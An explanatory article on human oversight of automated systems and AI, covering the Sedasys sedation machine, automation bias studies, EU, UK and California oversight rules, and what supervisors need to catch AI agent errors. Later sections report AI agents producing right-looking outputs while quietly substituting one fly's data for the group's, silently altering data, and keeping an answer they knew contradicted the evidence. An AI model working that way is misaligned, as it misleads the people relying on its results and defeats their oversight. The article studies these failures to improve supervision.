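# Human supervision of robots and automated systems when the supervisor does not understand the work

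## What does it mean for a person to supervise a robot?

Supervising a robot means watching a machine that works by itself and stepping in when the work goes wrong. "Robot" here includes factory arms and driverless cars, as well as programs that sort job applications or answer customers. The supervisor is anyone assigned to watch the system and correct or stop it, whatever their job title. Pilots and power-plant operators have worked this way for decades. Legislators, employers and AI companies now promise the same kind of supervision for much newer machines, often without specifying what the supervisor has to understand about the work.

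One such machine, Sedasys, sedated patients during colonoscopies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 2013. It pumped propofol, an anaesthetic that can stop a patient's breathing, into a vein, and it reduced or stopped the dose when its sensors detected that blood oxygen was falling or breathing was failing. The US label for propofol restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the nurses who gave it through Sedasys in the main trial had no such training. The gastroenterologist performing the colonoscopy directed them.

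The trial split 1,000 patients at eight sites between Sedasys, a machine that sedates patients with propofol, and the usual sedatives, which a nurse gave without the machine. Among the colonoscopy patients, those on Sedasys had fewer, shorter and shallower drops in blood oxygen, but they were more often sedated more deeply than intended. The FDA therefore approved the machine on conditions that were mostly about staff. Whoever ran the sedation had to study the pharmacology of propofol, the signs of a high-risk patient, the stages of sedation, and how to measure breathing and manage a blocked airway. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site for emergencies, because the FDA did not yet know whether a course and a simulator could replace an anaesthetist's hands-on experience.

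The FDA ordered a follow-up study of how trained users of Sedasys, an automated sedation system, responded to its alarms, with 866 patients and an expected response rate of 100%. A single confirmed failure to respond would have kept the anaesthetist on site. The maker withdrew Sedasys in March 2016, less than a year into a limited rollout, and gave little explanation (Gapinski, 2016).

### Four steps

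Supervision has four steps. The supervisor monitors the system and its readings, detects when something is abnormal, diagnoses the cause and seriousness of the problem, and intervenes. The FDA's training list roughly follows these steps. Reading a capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, is part of detection, knowing the pharmacology of propofol is part of diagnosis, and opening an airway is part of intervention.

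Sedasys took over some of these steps and left others to people. When a patient stopped breathing or blood oxygen fell too far, it sounded an alarm and stopped the drug by itself. It also sounded an alarm when heart rate or blood pressure went out of range, but it kept the drug running because the cause might have nothing to do with the sedation. The FDA gives the example of low blood pressure from a vasovagal reaction, the reflex behind ordinary fainting, for which reducing the drug may be the wrong response. Sedasys therefore handled monitoring and detection, while the FDA assigned diagnosis to the physician, who was also conducting the examination.

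Supervision fails if any one of the four steps fails. Suppose a supervisor gets each step right nine times in ten, provided the earlier ones went right. The chance of getting all four right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the supervisor fails to handle about a third of faults. If diagnosis succeeds only one time in ten and the other three steps always succeed, the supervisor still handles only one fault in ten, and louder alarms will not raise that rate.

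Engineers have called this kind of work supervisory control since the 1960s. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the idea to a 1967 paper by Ferrell and Sheridan. They explain the name by comparison with an office, where a boss gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer does the staff's part. The idea fitted aircraft, ships, chemical works, power stations and early industrial robots. Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle includes more than the four steps, because the supervisor also plans the work and instructs the computer beforehand, and learns from the outcome afterwards. The learning depends on the diagnosis, since a supervisor who never finds out why the machine failed has little to use in the next plan.

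These engineers kept a person in charge because, as Sheridan and Hennessy report, the prevailing view was that in most complex processes a human supervisor handled non-routine situations far better than any computer. This reasoning depends on the supervisor understanding the plant, and as early as 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation gradually weakens that understanding.

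### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A control loop is the cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, acts on them, and senses the result. A human is in the loop when a person must approve an action before it takes effect. For example, an email program may draft a reply and wait for its owner to press "send". A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of a lift whose doors close automatically, but whose operator can press "door open" for a late passenger. Under full automation the human is out of the loop, as with a street lamp that a light sensor switches on at dusk.

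Being in the loop differs most clearly from being on the loop when the supervisor does nothing. In the loop, the reply stays unsent because it needs the supervisor's approval, whereas on the loop, the doors close because nobody stopped them. A confused supervisor who freezes therefore stops the first kind of system but not the second. In practice, people in the loop seldom freeze for long, because work piles up and the easy way to clear it is to approve it.

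A person can be both on the loop and in the loop with the same machine, at different times. The Sedasys team was on the loop while the drug was flowing, because the machine could reduce the dose without approval. Once the machine had stopped the drug because of low oxygen or failing breathing, the team was in the loop, because only a clinician could restart it.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" became common in public debate through weapons policy. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* sorted armed robots by whether they fire only on a human command (in the loop), fire under the supervision of someone who can override them (on the loop), or fire with no human input. It also counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to matter. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International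 Human Rights Clinic, matches the on-the-loop weapon to what the US Defense Department's directive on such weapons calls a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", which the directive treats as one kind of autonomous weapon. Usage is still loose. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) describes "in the loop" as generally conveying some degree of direct human involvement, which is much weaker than a veto over every shot. In machine learning, the phrase often refers to people who label examples or correct outputs while a model learns.

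These definitions all specify the person's role in relation to the machine's action, but none requires the person to know what the machine is doing.

### Three kinds of missing knowledge

A supervisor can lack domain expertise, system knowledge or situation awareness. Domain expertise is the ability to do the work, or at least to judge it. System knowledge is knowing how this machine works, where it tends to fail and what its controls do. Situation awareness is knowing what the machine is doing now, what that means and what it will do next.

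People can have any of these without the others. The Sedasys nurse might know every button on the machine but little about anaesthesia. The anaesthetist whom the FDA wanted on site had full domain expertise, but would run in from another room without situation awareness, having seen nothing of the last ten minutes of the patient's sedation. The anaesthetist also might not know much about Sedasys.

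Recent jobs supervising humanoid robots tend to call for knowledge of the system more than of the task. Figure AI, a Californian robot maker, advertised in 2026 for a night-shift coordinator at $40 to $45 an hour to assign robots to tasks, watch their performance and respond to breakdowns. *US startup offers up to $45 an hour to 'babysit' humanoid robots*, in Hindustan Times, lists the requirements as experience leading people, some background in robots or machinery, and a readiness to decide alone when few engineers are around. These requirements concern the robots and the crew more than the tasks. At a Schaeffler factory in South Carolina, a humanoid robot called Digit operates a stamping press inside a plexiglass enclosure. Wilkins's *Factory Paying Human Worker to Watch Robot Worker All Day*, drawing on Wall Street Journal coverage, reports that the person watching it is a contractor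 for Agility, the robot's maker. Such a contractor may well know Digit better than the press.

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) allows overseers to be either domain experts, such as doctors or judges, who can evaluate a particular output, or people trained to spot AI failures who could not do the task themselves. In its hospital example, one person monitors the system's technical functions in aggregate while medical staff assess individual results. This division works as long as each fault is the responsibility of someone who can recognize it. A technical monitor can notice that a diagnostic program has begun flagging twice as many scans as last month, but a radiologist has to judge whether the program is wrong about one patient's scan.

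A supervisor needs more than knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements from earlier research: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce the risk, self-control (which a drunk or exhausted supervisor lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly.

### Automation bias

Even a supervisor who can understand the evidence may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alarm, despite available evidence to the contrary. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no alarm came (an error of omission).

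In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events and follow wrong instructions when they have a computer aid. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target in a simulated flying task while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always right.

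The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain this result. Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. But they did much worse on the few occasions when the aid was wrong, which are the occasions when a supervisor is needed.

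These were undergraduates with a few minutes' practice, and using the joystick took some of their attention. Experience may help less than one would hope, though. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency, the lax monitoring of a machine that occurs when people have other tasks to attend to, affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it.

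Unlike a supervisor who does not understand the work, the students could recognize the evidence they neglected, because anyone could see a gauge in the red. A nurse who cannot interpret a capnometer has no contrary evidence to neglect, and deferring to the machine may even be sensible. Warnings about automation bias would not help such a supervisor, who needs to learn what the reading means. The FDA's follow-up study had a related limit. It mainly measured the share of alarms that got a response, which leaves out the errors of omission that people make when no alarm sounds.

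### What oversight is for

Regulators have since written human supervision into AI law, most prominently in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, and usually call it human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written partly in response to such rules, offers a working definition of oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and a person assigned to watch a system who changes neither is not performing oversight.

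Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. This mainly requires situation awareness, but also the ability to do the job. The second is error detection, in which the person must notice that an output is inadequate while the system keeps running, and then decide whether to override it. The third is synergy, in which the supervisor corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that human and machine together do better than either would separately.

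Synergy between a supervisor and a machine is hard to achieve because supervisors also make errors. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and its supervisor corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs but spoils a share *f* of the right ones. The pair beats the machine alone only if *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*. If the system is wrong 6% of the time and the supervisor corrects half of its errors, the pair does worse than the machine alone once the supervisor spoils more than about 3% of the correct outputs. If the system improves until it is wrong 1% of the time, that limit falls to about half a percent. A supervisor therefore needs finer judgment to add anything as the machine improves, and a person who does not understand the work has no reliable way to tell which outputs to leave alone.

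## What do laws require of human supervisors, and on what evidence?

Human supervision appeals to lawmakers because it lets them allow an automated system without fully trusting it. Governments adopt algorithms to cut costs and to make decisions more accurately and consistently than their staff do. Critics say that many of these algorithms make frequent errors, that some treat women, minorities or poor people worse, and that a fixed rule cannot adapt to an unusual case. Requiring a person to check the output or make the final decision seems to address all of these complaints, because the person can correct mistakes, consider individual circumstances, and answer for the result.

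Laws that require a person to oversee software work only if that person can tell when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can do this. When policymakers do cite research on how people work with algorithms, they usually cite it to warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

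### What 41 policies ask for

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they require of people.

Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself, and many of them resemble the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Kenya and South Africa, for example, prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil allows them but gives the people affected certain protections. Twelve of the twenty include a right to have a human review the decision afterwards.

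Another fourteen documents stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires a human to have the final say in federal agency decisions that are likely to have a high social impact. Ten of the fourteen concern American tools that score defendants or families for risk. These ten come mostly from the developers, agencies and courts that promote or permit the tools, and they tend to present discretion as a reassurance. Arnold Ventures, which developed a risk score for use before trial, stresses that judges do not have to follow it.

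The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human input, to rule out rubber-stamping, where a person approves an output without examining it. Five of them are guidance and two are laws or bills, so the most demanding standard in Green's sample appeared mostly in documents with little legal force.

None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three common elements. The person must have the competence and authority to overrule the system, must understand how it works and reaches its outputs, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the system's answer. The competence in the first element presumably includes some domain expertise. The second element is system knowledge, and the third amounts to avoiding automation bias.

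### Can people do what the policies ask?

Green's first objection to these policies is that people mostly cannot do what they require.

The restriction on "solely" automated decisions is the easiest to get around because, read literally, it doesn't apply if an agency has a clerk click "approve" on every case. It also doesn't cover many of the systems that people protest about, because a human usually makes the final decision in courts and child welfare. The right to a later review helps people who know they have it and can afford to pursue it, but the decision may have caused harm by then.

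Green's evidence on discretion shows people failing in two opposite directions. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk scores, typically to detain people whose scores favor release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

It is hard to tell which of the judges' departures from the score were mistakes, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge may also know things about a defendant that the score leaves out. But this could explain the racial gap only if it were true far more often of Black defendants, and courts that permit risk scores because judges have discretion have not shown that it is.

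In Green's account, "meaningful" oversight does little better. Judges already have the authority to overrule the score, so granting it adds nothing. In the studies Green cites, explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use its predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. In one experiment, showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its errors. Automation bias also keeps people from weighing all the information, and it persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

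Green thinks the underlying problem is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making a prediction unaided. This seems right for a supervisor who has only the information the machine has. But a supervisor who has other information, or who can reliably recognise one kind of failure, may not need to predict better than the machine overall.

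Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have done this. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, staff see a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before deciding whether to investigate. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Green acknowledges that a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. A technical fault had caused the tool to show wrong scores for some calls, and staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

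This is good evidence that some people can supervise an algorithm. The staff knew the work and had the details of the call, so they could form an opinion without the score. But the evidence comes from one tool in one county. Staff can probably spot a score that doesn't fit the case more easily when the software has miscalculated it than when the software has correctly calculated a biased prediction. They also caught many of the errors but not all, which matters for the families in the remaining cases.

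### Do the rules make bad systems look safe?

Green's second objection follows from the first. If supervisors do not reliably catch errors, requiring supervision makes a faulty system look acceptable without making it much safer.

The main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required a list of criticisms of COMPAS to accompany the score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular. A score that never changes a sentence is useless, and if the score does change sentences, the court needed to establish that it was good enough to do so.

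Supervision can also shift the blame onto the supervisors. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they chose to put such a system to use.

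Officials in these cases cited human judgment to defend a questionable system, but the cases don't show how often a government would have rejected the system without that defence. Wisconsin's court might have permitted COMPAS anyway, for instance because it thought unaided sentencing was worse. It is plausible that supervision rules cause governments to adopt bad algorithms, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that supervisors miss errors. Green would replace the current approach with institutional oversight, in which an agency must publicly justify the algorithm and its supervision before using it.

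### What must the supervisor know under current law?

Green wrote while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Legislators have since passed several rules that describe the supervisor in more detail.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract. Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22, but the article sets no standard for the person involved. In 2018, European data protection authorities filled part of this gap with guidance that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

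The European Commission wants to drop the general ban on automated decisions and make such decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of digital rights groups, reports that a compromise draft among member states left this change out. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament had not yet adopted its own position then, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

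**The AI Act.** This law divides the duty between the company that builds a "high-risk" system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The builder's part is in the text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*. The builder must supply the system in such a way that supervisors can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
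- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign supervision to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

Most of the list in Article 14 concerns knowledge of the system and situation awareness. The list does not include the ability to do or judge the underlying work. "Competence" in Article 26 could cover this ability, but the article does not specify whether the supervisor of a hiring program must know about recruitment, software, or both. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement. The students in Skitka's flying experiment knew that their computer aid could make mistakes, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

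The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But national or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended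 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore start using a hiring program before December 2027 and run it unchanged for years without a duty under Article 26 to find a competent supervisor.

The European Union moved machinery, including factory robots, out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery regulation by August 2028, and these must reflect a list of AI Act provisions that includes Article 14 but not Article 26. The maker of an AI-controlled robot arm will therefore have to design it for human oversight, but nothing on the list requires the factory to choose someone competent to oversee it. Other workplace safety law may impose some of that duty.

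The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to educate staff who work with AI. Organisations previously had to ensure AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support its development. The law expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The stated reason for the change is the burden on smaller companies.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers companies that assign work through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing firms. They must employ enough supervisors with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects those supervisors from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. At least every two years, the company must evaluate how individual decisions made or supported by its systems affect workers, and must involve the workers' representatives.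 If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of rights, the company must take steps to prevent a repeat, up to abandoning the system. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024).

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the country's version of Article 22. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, as long as they inform those people and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", which puts into statute the word "meaningful" that Green found mostly in guidance. The Act does not define what the human has to know, although ministers can add detail by regulation.

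California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 on technology that replaces human decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Businesses must comply from January 2027. A business is exempt if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This comes closest to attaching a legal consequence to ignorance, because a business whose reviewer cannot interpret the output counts as using automated decision-making and must give people the notices and rights that go with it.

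| Rule | Competence | Training | Authority | Proof that supervision works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In guidance only | No | In guidance only | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, undefined | Yes, undefined | Yes | No trial with supervisors |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes, undefined | Yes, undefined | Yes, with protection from dismissal | Partly: evaluation of decisions at least every two years |
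| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not specified | No | Not specified | No |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Yes: must be able to interpret and use the output | No | Yes | No |

The last column is the weakest. The AI Act requires builders to design systems that people can oversee "effectively", but neither article requires anyone to plant errors in the output and count how many the supervisors catch. The platform directive comes closest to this, because its evaluation covers decisions that a system supported as well as those it made alone. A company could learn from that evaluation that its supervisors were letting bad suspensions through, but it could also report the overall effects on workers without looking at the supervisors separately.

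### Authority on paper

Companies can easily claim that their supervisors have competence, training and authority. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies preparing for Article 26 often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person could recognise a wrong output.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives examples of the difference this makes. The paper does not interpret the law, but several of its examples are directly relevant to the wording of the legislation.

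Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined how much help they received. Job-centre advisers had the authority to change the classification, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure what to do with them.

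The EDPS's conditions for supervision are close to those in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, but they include real freedom to overrule the system instead of self-control. At least on paper, the AI Act deals reasonably well with the means to intervene and the information needed to judge a decision. Freedom to overrule depends more on the employer, because an adviser who expects trouble for every override will rarely override the system. Of the five sets of rules in the table, only the platform directive explicitly protects the supervisor from such trouble.

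The EDPS also proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and set up its supervision accordingly. Its example is a police force in Durham, England, whose officers formally decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but frequently followed a risk tool. If the same presumption applied to Article 22, organisations would find it much harder to avoid the ban by having a clerk click "approve". One drawback is that an organisation might encourage staff to override the system just to escape the presumption, and Green's evidence suggests that many of those overrides would make decisions worse.

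### Reasons other than accuracy

Someone could accept all of the evidence about missed errors and still want human review. Green describes several reasons. One is that treating people as individuals requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethical questions or context. People also tend to see algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones, and to find evaluation by a machine dehumanising. A third reason is that due process requires that people can find out about a decision and challenge it. On this view, a person refused a benefit is owed a hearing by another person, even if the hearing doesn't reduce errors.

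This is a serious argument, and experiments on accuracy cannot refute it. But acting on it can lead to more wrong decisions, which lawmakers seldom mention. Suppose a benefits program wrongly decides 5% of claims, and 7% when officials review every decision. Among 10,000 claimants, 200 more people would then receive a wrong decision so that an official could review every case. Some people would accept that trade-off and others would not. A right to review on request may be better, since the reviewer then deals only with people who have something to say about the result, although Green is right that many of those harmed will never ask.

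The argument from dignity also does not excuse supervisors from understanding the work. Imagine a courier whose account is suspended for fraud after the app recorded a long detour that was caused by a closed road. If the reviewer can see only the word "fraud" on a screen, the courier can talk to a human but cannot have the explanation properly considered. The reviewer needs to know what the system recorded, what the company's rules are and how deliveries work, and must be able to lift the suspension. The platform directive partly addresses this by requiring platforms to give written reasons for a suspension, reply to any request for review within two weeks, and provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision.

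This kind of review needs a different test from the error rate. One could check whether the reasons given are specific to the case, how long a reply takes, and how often the reviewer reverses a decision when the complaint is sound. Accountability needs a separate check, because the person named on a decision may have little control over it. In Detroit, the people who could be identified and disciplined had not chosen the facial recognition system.

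## What must a supervisor know to catch a mistake?

The EU's AI Act requires supervisors to be competent but does not specify what they must be competent at. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, gives a more detailed answer for AI agents, which take a goal, make their own plan and carry it out through software tools. The report draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory analyses.

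### Four conditions

According to Passi and Singh, the supervisor of an AI agent needs:

- knowledge of what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its controls do;
- observation of what it does, including the intermediate steps and assumptions behind its output;
- control over how it works, such as limits on the files it may open;
- the means to intervene in time, by pausing, redirecting or shutting down the agent, or undoing its work.

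The builders of the agents that Passi and Singh examined concentrated on intervention, and sometimes control, and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control", because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any point.

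Being able to interrupt an agent is little help to a supervisor who cannot tell when to do it. Suppose an agent is removing duplicates from a hospital's patient records and starts deleting the records of different people who share a name. Even with a working stop button, the supervisor has to see which records are being deleted and know that two Maria Garcias with different birth dates are two patients. Without both, the supervisor has no reason to stop the agent, because the progress bar is still moving normally.

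Some failures take much less understanding to catch. Anyone can see that a smoking factory robot needs to stop. A stop button can therefore protect against obvious failures, provided that stopping is safe, but not against ones that look like normal work.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available, what each would do, and which result would be best. They group knowledge and observation as "epistemic access", and add self-control and good intentions, which Passi and Singh leave out. The requirements that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* takes from earlier research come from this paper.

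A supervisor usually needs domain expertise to judge which result would be best. Passi and Singh define knowledge mostly as knowledge of the system, and they discuss domain expertise mainly in their advice to deployers. This is a little odd, because their most striking case depends on domain expertise.

### One fly in place of the group

In one of the laboratory's tests, the agent had to compare fruit flies' forward speed with a small light on and with it off. Experimenters had switched the light on and off while filming the flies, and tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The laboratory normally computes the averages for each fly separately and then averages across the flies.

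The agent produced a tidy file with numbers in the range that the test counted as correct, so the team at first thought it had succeeded. When they retraced its steps, they found that it had skipped the separate averages and used data from one fly with a heavily labelled track in place of the whole group's. By chance, this fly moved at close to the group's average speed.

Suppose five flies average 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 millimetres per second with the light on. The group's average is 12, the same as the third fly's. An agent that uses only the third fly's data gets the right average, but one that uses only the first fly's reports 8. Even the correct average doesn't show that the fastest fly moved twice as fast as the slowest, which a biologist would want to know before drawing conclusions about the light.

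The number was right, so the method hardly matters for this one question. But the laboratory already knew the answer and was testing whether scientists could trust the agent with new data, where nobody knows the answer and the agent will not always be lucky. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) describes a similar danger, that an agent can return a correct result while silently altering the data it works on.

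Seeing the error took fairly little knowledge. A supervisor had to know that each fly counts separately, and then had to look at the steps. Someone who read the agent's code without knowing this might have noticed that it used only one fly, but could have taken that for a sensible shortcut.

Right-looking results that rest on wrong reasoning are not rare in the few experiments that have looked for them. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents discovery tasks in a simulation. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model and 3 of 8 with other models, the agents reached such results through reasoning that failed when conditions changed. There were too few runs to give a reliable rate.

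Some checks require less expertise than retracing the agent's steps. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) points out that a correct answer alone cannot show how much the agent relied on the data supplied. It proposes comparing the agent's answers on paired versions of the data. In the fly test, a supervisor could double the speed of every fly except the one that the agent used, then run the analysis again. The result should rise a lot. If it does not change, the agent has ignored the other flies. But someone still has to know how the answer ought to change. Eulig's checks have the same limit. A supervisor needs to know only the agent's claim to test it under new conditions, and this exposes claims that are too general. Catching the other faulty cases requires knowing the right quantity to measure, because the result has to be recalculated.

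The laboratory could also have told the agent to average each fly first. Passi and Singh report that the team debated how much of the method to put in its instructions. Sparse instructions left more of the method for the agent to choose, but the project's supervisor feared that with full ones the team would "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would show little about the agent. That concern does not apply in everyday use, but a user who does not know the method cannot write it into the instructions, so control depends on domain expertise too.

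### A shift of one frame

In another of the laboratory's tests, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The project's lead researcher could check the analysis by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs over time. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, something went wrong before the labelling. The check takes seconds, but a supervisor has to know how a fly walks to use it.

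The agent calculates the leg's speed from its position, smooths out the noise, and labels the leg as swinging when the speed exceeds 20 millimetres per second. These labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also needs a second file that records when it walks, and the two files have to line up frame by frame.

Python numbers the first frame 0, whereas MATLAB numbers it 1, so frame 500 in MATLAB is frame 499 in Python. An agent that copies the number across unchanged is off by one frame, and every label can end up on the wrong moment of the fly's movement. The program still runs without errors, the legs still alternate, and the plot looks plausible.

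Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three parts. The information must be available, and the supervisor must notice it and interpret it correctly. With the one-frame shift, the information is in the files but is not noticeable in the plot. A biologist who has studied flies for decades could easily miss it. A programmer who has moved data between Python and MATLAB before would know to look for it, but might not know whether one frame matters to the biology.

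### Ninety messages for one question

Retracing an agent's steps can also take more work than the task seems to warrant. Passi and Singh describe Magentic-One, a team of five agents that had to find which two presidential birthplaces in the United States are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long.

The example comes from Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, who chose it because the agents consistently got it wrong. The right answer is Braintree and Honolulu. Six people with computing backgrounds looked for the errors in this run and a similar one. They had 15 minutes for each run. Although they knew the right answers from the start, they spent about ten minutes reading before they tried to change anything. Epperson and colleagues then gave eight other people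 a summary of the errors in one of the two runs and half an hour to steer the agents to the right answer, and two of the eight succeeded. A 2026 agent would probably get the question right, but its log would not necessarily be easier to read.

Someone with a list of presidential birthplaces and a map could have checked the answer without opening the log. When only the answer matters, domain expertise can save a supervisor a lot of reading. It saves less in work like the fly analysis, where a correct number does not show that the agent used an acceptable method.

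### Four supervisors compared

Domain expertise and system knowledge are separate, so a supervisor can have both, only one or neither. The table compares these four kinds of supervisor, assuming that all can see the agent's records and have time to read them. The comparison is inferred from the cases and does not measure detection rates.

| Supervisor has | Can probably catch | Will probably miss |
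|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise and system knowledge | One fly used for the whole group; the one-frame shift | Errors in an area that neither kind of knowledge covers |
| Domain expertise only | Implausible results; a wrong method, if the steps are readable | The one-frame shift; faults typical of this agent |
| System knowledge only | The one-frame shift; mixed-up files; ignored limits | One fly used for the whole group; plausible but false results |
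| Neither | Crashes, empty files, long delays | Anything that looks like finished work |

Two failures in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) show how knowing programming differs from knowing the science. In the first, an agent running a simulation of atoms mistook a folder for a file and blamed the resulting problem on the heating rate. A programmer could catch this without knowing any physics. In the second, an agent had to identify a molecule from its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which contains signals from the molecule's hydrogen atoms. The molecule it proposed should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the mismatch and still gave that molecule as its final answer. A programmer could see the mismatch but not judge how serious it was, while a chemist would probably reject the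 answer.

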